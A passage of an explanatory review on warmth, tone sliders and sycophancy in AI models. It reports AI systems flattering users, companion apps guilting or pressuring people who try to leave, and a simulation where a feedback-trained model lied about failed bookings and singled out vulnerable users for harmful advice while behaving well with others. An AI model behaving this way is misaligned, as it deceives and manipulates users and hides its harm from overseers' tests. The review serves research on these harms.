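They also tested how models respond when users express a feeling alongside a factual question, and their results differ from the Oxford study's. Emotional remarks made the models' answers more honest on the pressure test, but usually made their medical reasoning worse. Llama's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered with advice about crisis support. A runner who mentions both despair and a sore knee might get a helpline number but no advice about the knee.

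### Training a warm model to hold firm

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose changing the training conversations so that the assistant's warmth no longer goes with giving in to the user. Agreeableness is the Big Five trait associated with cooperation and avoiding conflict, and the low-agreeableness persona belongs to the user rather than the assistant. GPT-4o rewrote the users' messages to sound blunt, sceptical and resistant to pressure, and rewrote the assistant's replies to stay warm while calming things down.

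Cheung and Yang tested four small models on harmful requests. When asked for torture instructions, a model with ordinary warmth training promised to be "here for you every step of the way" and named some methods. The model trained on difficult users apologised warmly and named none. Training on difficult users reduced harmful answers in all four models and kept them warmer than the originals. Its advantage over ordinary warmth training was less certain. When the researchers compared the two on the same source conversations and corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in one model on one safety test and in two models on the other.

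They attribute the improvement to the new data, which they say separates warmth from compliance inside the model. Their measurements give this little support, because ordinary warmth training separated the two by nearly as much. They also measured refusals rather than accuracy or flattery, so a coach trained this way might be better at refusing to help with a starvation diet but no better at telling Maya that she is behind.

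Developers could still adapt the idea to coaching by training models on conversations in which a discouraged user argues for the wrong plan and the coach stays both kind and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. Rewarding empathy alone seems less promising. When Shi and colleagues trained one model with a reward centred on empathy, its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its scores for general knowledge and honesty each fell by about 6 points.

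### Steering a model towards joy or anger

Developers can also change a model's tone while it is running, without retraining it or changing the prompt. They use a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. To find the direction for joy, they can compare the model's average activity on joyful texts with its activity on other texts. In simplified form, steering changes the activity h at one layer of the model to

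h + βv,

where v is the direction for joy and β sets the strength. An app could connect a slider directly to β.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts and fine-tuning in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. Prompts were the most reliable way to produce an emotion, but words such as "slightly" and "intensely" gave only partial control over its strength. Moving a prompt-based slider from +2 to +3 may therefore change very little. Steering vectors gave smoother control, but the text deteriorated when the steering was too strong. In one set-up, raising the steering strength, β, from 0.55 to 0.80 cut the fluency score from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5.

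When the researchers steered a Llama model towards joy or anger, it also became less likely to correct false information in a question. Joy made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, and it was also more willing to answer them when the researchers used a prompt instead of a vector to elicit joy. Anger made its language more toxic but made it more careful with private information.

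Joy and anger both weakened the model's corrections, so strong emotion may be part of the problem, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Results for two emotions in one model are only weak evidence, but they are a reason to test the expressiveness slider as well as the positivity slider in a system like Fang and colleagues'.

### What flattery does to the person flattered

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people don't discount flattering replies. The researchers first compared 11 LLMs with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time. In a case described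 by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or questioned their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that was either flattering or not. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering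 AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

One experiment also varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did whether they believed the advice came from a person or an AI. Choosing a plainer voice therefore wouldn't protect Maya from a coach that endorses her excuses, and a label reading "written by AI" probably wouldn't either. A warm style did no detectable harm when the replies took the same position, so the main danger of warmth may be that it changes the position the AI takes.

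These experiments measured people's intentions after a single exchange and didn't record whether anyone apologised. The "dependence" in the title is a wish to use the AI again, which is much weaker than emotional dependence. Missing a run also doesn't wrong anyone else, so the nearest equivalent in coaching would be Maya's willingness to change her plan after a bad week. If flattery weakens that willingness too, an app that learns from her ratings will favour messages that make her less likely to change.

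### From retraining to a slider

A slider like Fang and colleagues' only changes a number in the prompt, a much lighter intervention than retraining a model on thousands of replies. Ibrahim and colleagues also put their warmth instructions in the prompts of three of the original models. Accuracy sometimes fell, but by less than after retraining and less consistently. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user had expressed a false belief.

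Shi and colleagues came closer to testing a slider by giving two models prompts at four levels of warmth. The figures below are percentages. "Agrees with user" is how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion.

| Model and test | Minimal | Light | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 91.5 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, common misconceptions | 82.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
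| GPT-4o-mini, agrees with user | 93.1 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Llama-8b, common misconceptions | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama-8b, medical reasoning | 43.4 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama-8b, agrees with user | 96.3 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On these tests, extra warmth up to the moderate level lowered scores only slightly, except that GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score and Llama's medical reasoning score each fell by almost 4 points. Llama did clearly worse at the extreme level, but that prompt made emotional connection the model's "highest priority", so it changed the model's goals as well as its tone. A warmth slider could accidentally change both too if its top setting used similar wording.

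The agreement figures show little about the effect of warmth, because both models already agreed with the user more than 90% of the time at the lowest warmth setting, which left little room for an increase. A different prompt, which put accuracy first and warmth second, reduced Llama's agreement from 96% to 77%. That is still high, but it was a bigger improvement than any warmth setting produced.

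Some apps offer named characters instead of a slider. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had simulated users ask them to agree with various opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often. But playing almost any character made most models agree less than they did by default. Llama-8b agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% on average in character. So a gentle coach might flatter Maya more than a strict one would, but less than the default assistant.

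A coach also knows more about the user than the models in any of these tests did. Kelley and Riedl found that in debates, a description of the user usually made models more open to that user's opinion. A coach with months of Maya's notes has a much fuller description, including the reasons she has given for skipping runs. The slider's effect could depend on how much of this information the model can see.

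### A test that holds the facts fixed

The existing experiments do not establish whether advice gets worse when a user moves the tone slider and nothing else changes. A developer could test this fairly easily.

The developer would start with about 200 coaching situations. Experienced coaches would agree in advance on the facts and advice each message must contain. For Maya, these are the three missed runs, the warning about the race and the 20-minute run tomorrow. Some situations should contain good news, so that the test can also catch errors caused by a gloomy setting. Others should include sadness, a false belief or both, because the warm models did worst under those conditions.

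The same model would then write messages for every situation, with only the slider settings changing in the prompt. Moving positivity through its seven settings with expressiveness at zero, then moving expressiveness with positivity at zero, gives 13 combinations. Five messages for each combination in every situation would make 13,000 in total. The developer could repeat the test with and without a stored profile of the user. People should also rate a sample for tone, since a slider that doesn't change the tone would pass the test easily.

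Scoring is harder, because a cheerful message may seem more helpful than it is. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) proposes a "deletion test", in which raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and judge whether what remains is still a complete answer. The raters also need checking. *FIGS* (2026) describes 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning but different conclusions, one justified and the other simply agreeing with the user. A good rater should score these differently. The slider test also needs pairs with the same content but different warmth, which a good rater should score the same.

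In simplified form, the analysis would estimate

score = a<sub>i</sub> + b × s,

where a<sub>i</sub> reflects how easy situation i is, s is the slider setting and b is the change in score for each step. Suppose the warning appears in 96% of messages at zero and 84% at +3. Then b is −4 percentage points per step, and a user who likes cheerful messages is losing about one warning in eight. If b is close to zero, the developer still has to show that the test could have detected a loss big enough to matter. The average could also hide a sudden drop at the top setting, like Llama's, so the developer should look at each setting separately.

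The result would apply only to the model tested. Ariel and Laban found that the share of replies that gave comfort in place of needed help ranged from 0% to almost 38% across 18 models, and that stronger models generally did better. Most of the models in the warmth experiments are now old, and a current one might pass the test easily. It might also fail after an update, so the developer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

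As a last step, the developer could show people the messages and ask how likely the runner is to be ready for the race. If readers of the cheerful version are much more optimistic than readers of the plain one, the tone is misleading them even though the message includes every fact.

If the slider does remove facts, the developer could have the model write a plain message first, then reword it in a second step that the slider controls. The model would then have a finished answer to preserve, as GPT-4o did when it rewrote the Oxford training data. But when Cheung and Yang checked 100 of their rewritten examples by hand, only 95 had kept their original content. At that rate, a coach that sends one message a day would change the content of about 18 a year, so the app should also compare each reworded message with the plain one before Maya sees it.

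## ChatGPT's 2025 update and companion apps that discourage leaving

A developer who tests a coach after every update can still miss faults that the tests don't look for. In April 2025, OpenAI ran several kinds of test on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the people who tried it liked it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday because it was too flattering.

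OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. Neither account reprints any of the replies. A positivity slider wouldn't have fixed the problem, because a model that always sides with the user will sound angry when the user is angry and hopeless when the user is hopeless.

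### How users' ratings entered training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

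A toy calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose training gives each reply the score

(1 − w) × p + w × t,

where p is the primary signal, t is the chance of a thumbs-up and w is the weight on users' ratings. Maya asks whether another week off will matter. A frank reply has p = 0.8 and t = 0.4, while a flattering one has p = 0.6 and t = 0.9. With w at 0.15, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to about 0.65. With w at 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Two changes that each added 0.15 to the weight would look harmless in separate tests and tip the balance together.

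OpenAI similarly explains that the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Stored memories also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company calls this an early assessment and does not provide the actual weights or an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

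### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. In a separate trial, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used ChatGPT.

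A more fundamental flaw in that trial was that it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had just added to training. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval, even if more users take part.

The only warning came from experienced staff who had chatted with the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust users' favourable ratings over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

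OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, to test models for sycophancy before release, and to announce even subtle updates, since it hadn't announced this one. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities. Offering more choice of tone is a reasonable response to 500 million weekly users with different tastes, but it doesn't stop a model from agreeing with users too readily.

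### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

Many people liked GPT-4o, including its flattery. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study by Lai of posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 13% of the posts mentioned practical dependence, such as work that people had built around the model. About 27% showed signs of attachment. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Some users had named GPT-4o and relied on it for emotional support.

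Harvard Business School's Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared this episode with an earlier one at Replika, an AI companion app for friendship or romance. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

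Part of this rise must come from users' ordinary annoyance at a product that had got worse for them. But posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These words are not diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably keener users than most.

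ChatGPT's case is more relevant to tone tuning than Replika's, whose users lost a whole activity. GPT-5 could do most of what GPT-4o did but reportedly sounded colder and flattered people less. OpenAI had also announced GPT-5 in advance, so the distress can't have come only from surprise. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than tone, so the study can't isolate how much of the reaction was to the lost warmth.

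How people understand the change may also affect how hard they take it. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper, reports that some users see their companion as separate from the company that runs it, so they can believe that the companion still exists and that the company has trapped or censored it. People who think the loss is reversible may get stuck trying to bring the old personality back. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines the methods they use, including written instructions meant to restore a companion after an update. It draws on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, a survey of 43 people and interviews.

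OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had explained that newer models had more personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. It could still be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 500 million is half a million. Business customers kept GPT-4o inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

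### ChatGPT's tone controls in late 2026

The controls arrived in stages. In November 2025, OpenAI released a warmer model, GPT-5.1, which Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) thought could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. New preset styles came with it. Separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm followed on 19 December, as reported in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. By late 2026, users had these options:

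| Setting | Choices | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Base style and tone | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical | Default |
| Warmth | More, Default, Less | Default |
| Enthusiasm | More, Default, Less | Default |
| Headers and lists | More, Default, Less | Default |
| Emoji | More, Default, Less | Default |

The settings combine with any instructions and memories ChatGPT has stored, and a memory can override a preset. If Maya once told it that she prefers serious answers, choosing "Quirky" may have little visible effect. No setting directly controls positivity or calmness, though OpenAI says that less enthusiasm sounds calmer. There is also no setting for how readily ChatGPT agrees with the user.

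OpenAI says that changing the preset affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* likewise says that users keep "the same capabilities" when they adjust warmth or enthusiasm. OpenAI doesn't promise on either page that answers will stay as accurate or as frank. This matters because the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments made more mistakes even though they mostly kept their scores on standard tests of ability.

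OpenAI promises that replies will keep the same length and completeness, but only when the user chooses less warmth or less enthusiasm. Its examples suggest why the promise might be harder to keep when the user chooses more. For a request for tips on preparing for a job interview, the less warm reply lists researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming the arrangements. The warmer reply begins "You've got this" and includes a few strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team, but leaves out researching the company and confirming the arrangements. The more enthusiastic reply also drops two of the five tips. The examples are short and were probably written to show the tone, but OpenAI chose them to illustrate a setting that is supposed to change only the "vibe".

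The presets also differ in content. OpenAI describes Candid as giving honest feedback and pointing out risks and gaps. In one example, someone asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. Candid replies "Probably, yeah" and gives reasons, while Default says such worries are totally normal but doesn't say whether the person is overthinking. Candid would probably suit Maya best, since it combines encouragement with plain warnings, but a coach should be frank with her about risks in any style.

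Most people probably never open these menus, so the default matters most. OpenAI calls it "clear and neutral", although its sample answer about ants that grow fungi begins, "Yep—some ants are basically tiny mushroom farmers." In June 2026, OpenAI made its default model more conversational, according to *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026). "More warmth" means warmer than a default that OpenAI can change, so the tone of Maya's coaching could change even if she leaves every setting alone.

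In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer found that the controls worked immediately and could make ChatGPT sound like either a human resources department or an overdramatic friend. The controls haven't ended the protests, though. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reported anger at the retirement of some voice modes. Later that month, its *‘So many of us DON'T want this!’* described users who dreaded another change in December, including one who complained of losing a personality they had worked hard to craft.

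### People who like the praise

Some people know that a chatbot is flattering them and enjoy it anyway. In *‘I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits’*, Caddy (2026) found the constant praise annoying and then met people who love it. "We're lonely, not stupid," a user of AI companions named Kay told Axios in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026).

Their case is good, within limits. Someone who finds human company exhausting or hard to come by may get real comfort from a warm reply without believing that the software cares about them. De Freitas himself says that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. Such attachment also seems less common than the alarm about it suggests. In a survey in the United States and Britain that Axios cites, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship.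 Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34, the age group most likely to feel a bond with an AI, felt one.

A few people find their attachment to a companion hard to manage. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion. She was working with a therapist to reduce the time she spent with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Her example shows that someone can value a companion and also want to use it less, though it doesn't show that warmth caused her difficulty.

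If Maya selects "More" warmth, she changes only the replies she receives. But if she gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up and the developer trains the model on ratings, she helps make it more flattering for everybody, including people who would never have chosen that. A tone setting is therefore the fairer way to satisfy people who like praise, provided it doesn't change the facts in the replies.

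Whether ChatGPT still flatters people by default is disputed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported in September 2026 that some users thought it was as bad as ever. The reviewer tried five ways to get flattery and agreement from it, and came away with a different impression. One person's five tests can't settle the question, and neither can users' complaints, because people use the word "sycophantic" loosely.

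### Answering a goodbye with guilt

Companion apps have a stronger reason than a coach to keep people talking, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these apps do when a user wants to leave.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, as they would to a person. The researchers found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, appearing in more than half of the longest ones. An app's most engaged users are therefore the most likely to signal that they are about to leave.

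The researchers then examined six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and say something like "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times with each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbye. They found emotional manipulation, as they defined it, in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's widely quoted 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

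The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Some offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hadn't seen. In about 13%, the companion acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, sometimes by pretending to grab their arm.

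These categories cover very different degrees of pressure. Friends often say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, and excluding that tactic would make the totals much lower. A reply that claims the companion can't live without the user is harder to excuse. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. Flourish's result shows that a developer can make a companion that lets users leave.

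### More time, but not more enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

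| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

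All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective reply promised one more thing, and the researchers' analysis traced its effect to curiosity. The other replies also made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer, perhaps because they were correcting or scolding the chatbot. Guilt explained none of the effect, although several of the replies seem designed to cause it. The researchers suggest that a single short chat does not build enough of a relationship for guilt to matter. If so, guilt could matter more to someone who has used a companion for a year.

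Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time either. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those promised one more thing were more curious than those given a neutral farewell, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

Politeness may have played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One told the companion, "You take care of yourself too".

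The effects are smaller than the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement suggests, because people who received the neutral farewell sent only about one message for every four participants. The longest average stay was under two minutes. Participants had also said goodbye on instruction, at the end of a paid session, so many may have had no strong wish to leave. Asking "What is it?" out of curiosity when someone has one more thing to say is hardly a loss of self-control, let alone emotional dependence, even though the people who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more.

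Pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, but the curiosity hook didn't, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that monitored cancellations would therefore learn to drop the guilt and keep the hook. The engagement version of Maya's app might select "Before you go, I noticed something about your running" because she stays longest after it. She might then go to bed too late to run in the morning, but she would probably never complain about the message.

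### Training that finds the people who can be swayed

De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the apps answer goodbyes this way. Developers may have written the behavior into a prompt, or it may have emerged from training. On some apps, users also create the characters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation how a model could learn to manipulate users from their ratings alone, without being told to.

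They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, and another language model judged whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training made the approved replies more likely, and the researchers repeated the process with the updated model. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to earn approval. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a user was unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the bad consequences, much as Maya's coach left out the warning about her race.

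In these first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then ran conversations modelled on therapy in which only 2% of users would approve of encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Their profiles hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else proper advice. It did the same when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other clues.

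Simple arithmetic explains why being so few didn't protect these users. Suppose that a harmful reply raises the average score by g among the people who can be swayed and lowers it by l among the rest. If the model has to treat everyone alike, the harmful reply pays only when

0.02g > 0.98l,

which means that g must be more than 49 times l. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can give the harmful reply only to the 2%, and then any gain at all is worth having. Personal details, such as a coach's stored memories of Maya, make that possible.

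The obvious safeguards only partly worked. The researchers mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to discouraging people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That behaviour was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

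The study is limited because no real people gave ratings and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. They admit that one set-up, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They claim only that some real users probably give similar ratings. Similar behaviour did appear in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with real users since then, but later evidence supports parts of it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments confirmed that people reward flattery, as the simulated users did. The closest real-world case is OpenAI's 2025 update. As in the experiment, a signal from users' ratings entered training, the model became more sycophantic, and it did well on the usual tests. However, OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. The model seems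 to have flattered users in general, which is probably why the company noticed within days.

A model that flattered only the few users who responded to it would be much harder to catch. If it gave bad advice to all of the 2% and nobody else, a test on a random sample of users would find bad advice in only one conversation in 50, and the other 49 people would have nothing to report. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend examining suspicious conversations in the training data instead of relying on average scores. For a coaching app, that would mean comparing the messages sent to different kinds of user, starting with those who most often follow the coach's advice.

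## Month-long trials of warmer and cooler AI

Comparing the messages that different users receive can show whether a model treats some of them worse, but not how months of a warm tone affect users. The protests over GPT-4o are also poor evidence of those effects, because the people who posted had chosen to use the chatbot and to protest. To find out whether warmth itself makes people attached, researchers have to assign users at random to a warmer or cooler chatbot and follow them for months.

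In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmer and cooler AI with about 2,000 people for four weeks. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### Five strengths of friendliness

The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had life experiences, gradually reveals more about "itself" and shows an interest in keeping the user company. A relationship-avoiding AI is formal and impersonal. These are the warm and the cool AI below, although they differ in more than tone.

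The team trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 is the unmodified model.

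Prompting the models to be warmer or cooler would have been simpler than steering them, but participants could have undone it. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, such as being spoken to like a close friend, prompted models moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25. Participants in the trial therefore could not change the warmth they were given, which is good for an experiment but differs from a product that lets users adjust warmth with a slider.

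In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that higher strengths of the vector made the model seem warmer and no less coherent. But the model also agreed with people more readily, and its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The main trial used a narrower range of strengths, but some of the apparent effect of warmth may still come from the model agreeing with people more.

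### Twenty conversations

The 2,028 people who signed up were British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race. They talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday and earned £12 an hour. Like the strength of the vector, the conversation topic and the AI's memory were assigned at random. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships, while the other half debated British policy with an AI that argued for a proposal. Separately, half of all participants had an AI with a memory, which received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them.

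In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered more questions about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Comparisons between the two trials are therefore less reliable than comparisons within either one.

### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can want to play the machines more while enjoying them less. Emotional dependence on an AI would be a milder case of this.

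Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and how engaging the AI was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly by asking participants each week how much they agreed with the statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

After the first conversation, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cool one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm AI had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cool AI had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cool AI more engaging. A developer who compared engagement ratings after a day of testing would have chosen the warm AI with some confidence, but people found it no more helpful than the cool one at any stage.

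Liking fell over the month, but sadness rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and faster where the AI was warmer. Over the month, sadness was 6 points higher with the warm AI than with the cool one. Most of the weekly increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. The end of a paid routine could also explain some of the increase, but not the difference between the warm and cool AI, because everyone's pay was ending.

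People also felt less understood every week in all groups. The score fell fastest with the warm AI, although it had a 10-point lead on this measure. Growing attachment and fading excitement would not be unusual in a marriage, but this decline makes the pattern look less healthy here.

Reporting sadness on a questionnaire takes little effort, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so the time spent saying goodbye was unpaid. About 44% said goodbye after the month. The odds were half as high after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. Good manners probably explain much of that 28%, but not the increase after a month. Overall, participants did not say goodbye to the warm AI significantly more often than to the cool one, partly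 because people with the very coldest AI said goodbye surprisingly often. About 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

After the month, people who'd had the warm AI also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future almost 6 points higher than those who'd had the cool one. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This experimental result supports the worry behind socioaffective alignment, since a month with a warm coach could itself lead Maya to ask for more warmth.

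### Moderate warmth attached people most

Engagement, sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a warmth of around +0.5 and lower at +1, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. An AI that claims too much feeling or experience may put people off.

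Moderate warmth may well be the most pleasant setting, but in this trial it was also the one that people most regretted losing. This complicates the design of a tone slider, because designers would naturally treat moderate warmth as the cautious choice and put any warning at the warmest setting. Huang, Xu and Hong even recommended moderate emotion as a default.

Ordinary chatbots are already close to that level. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about one point a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of about 0.28.

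### What people talked about

The topic of conversation also had effects, and on some measures they were larger than those of warmth. The figures are differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, averaged over the month for questions people answered repeatedly.

| Measure | Warm AI compared with cool | Personal topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
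| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

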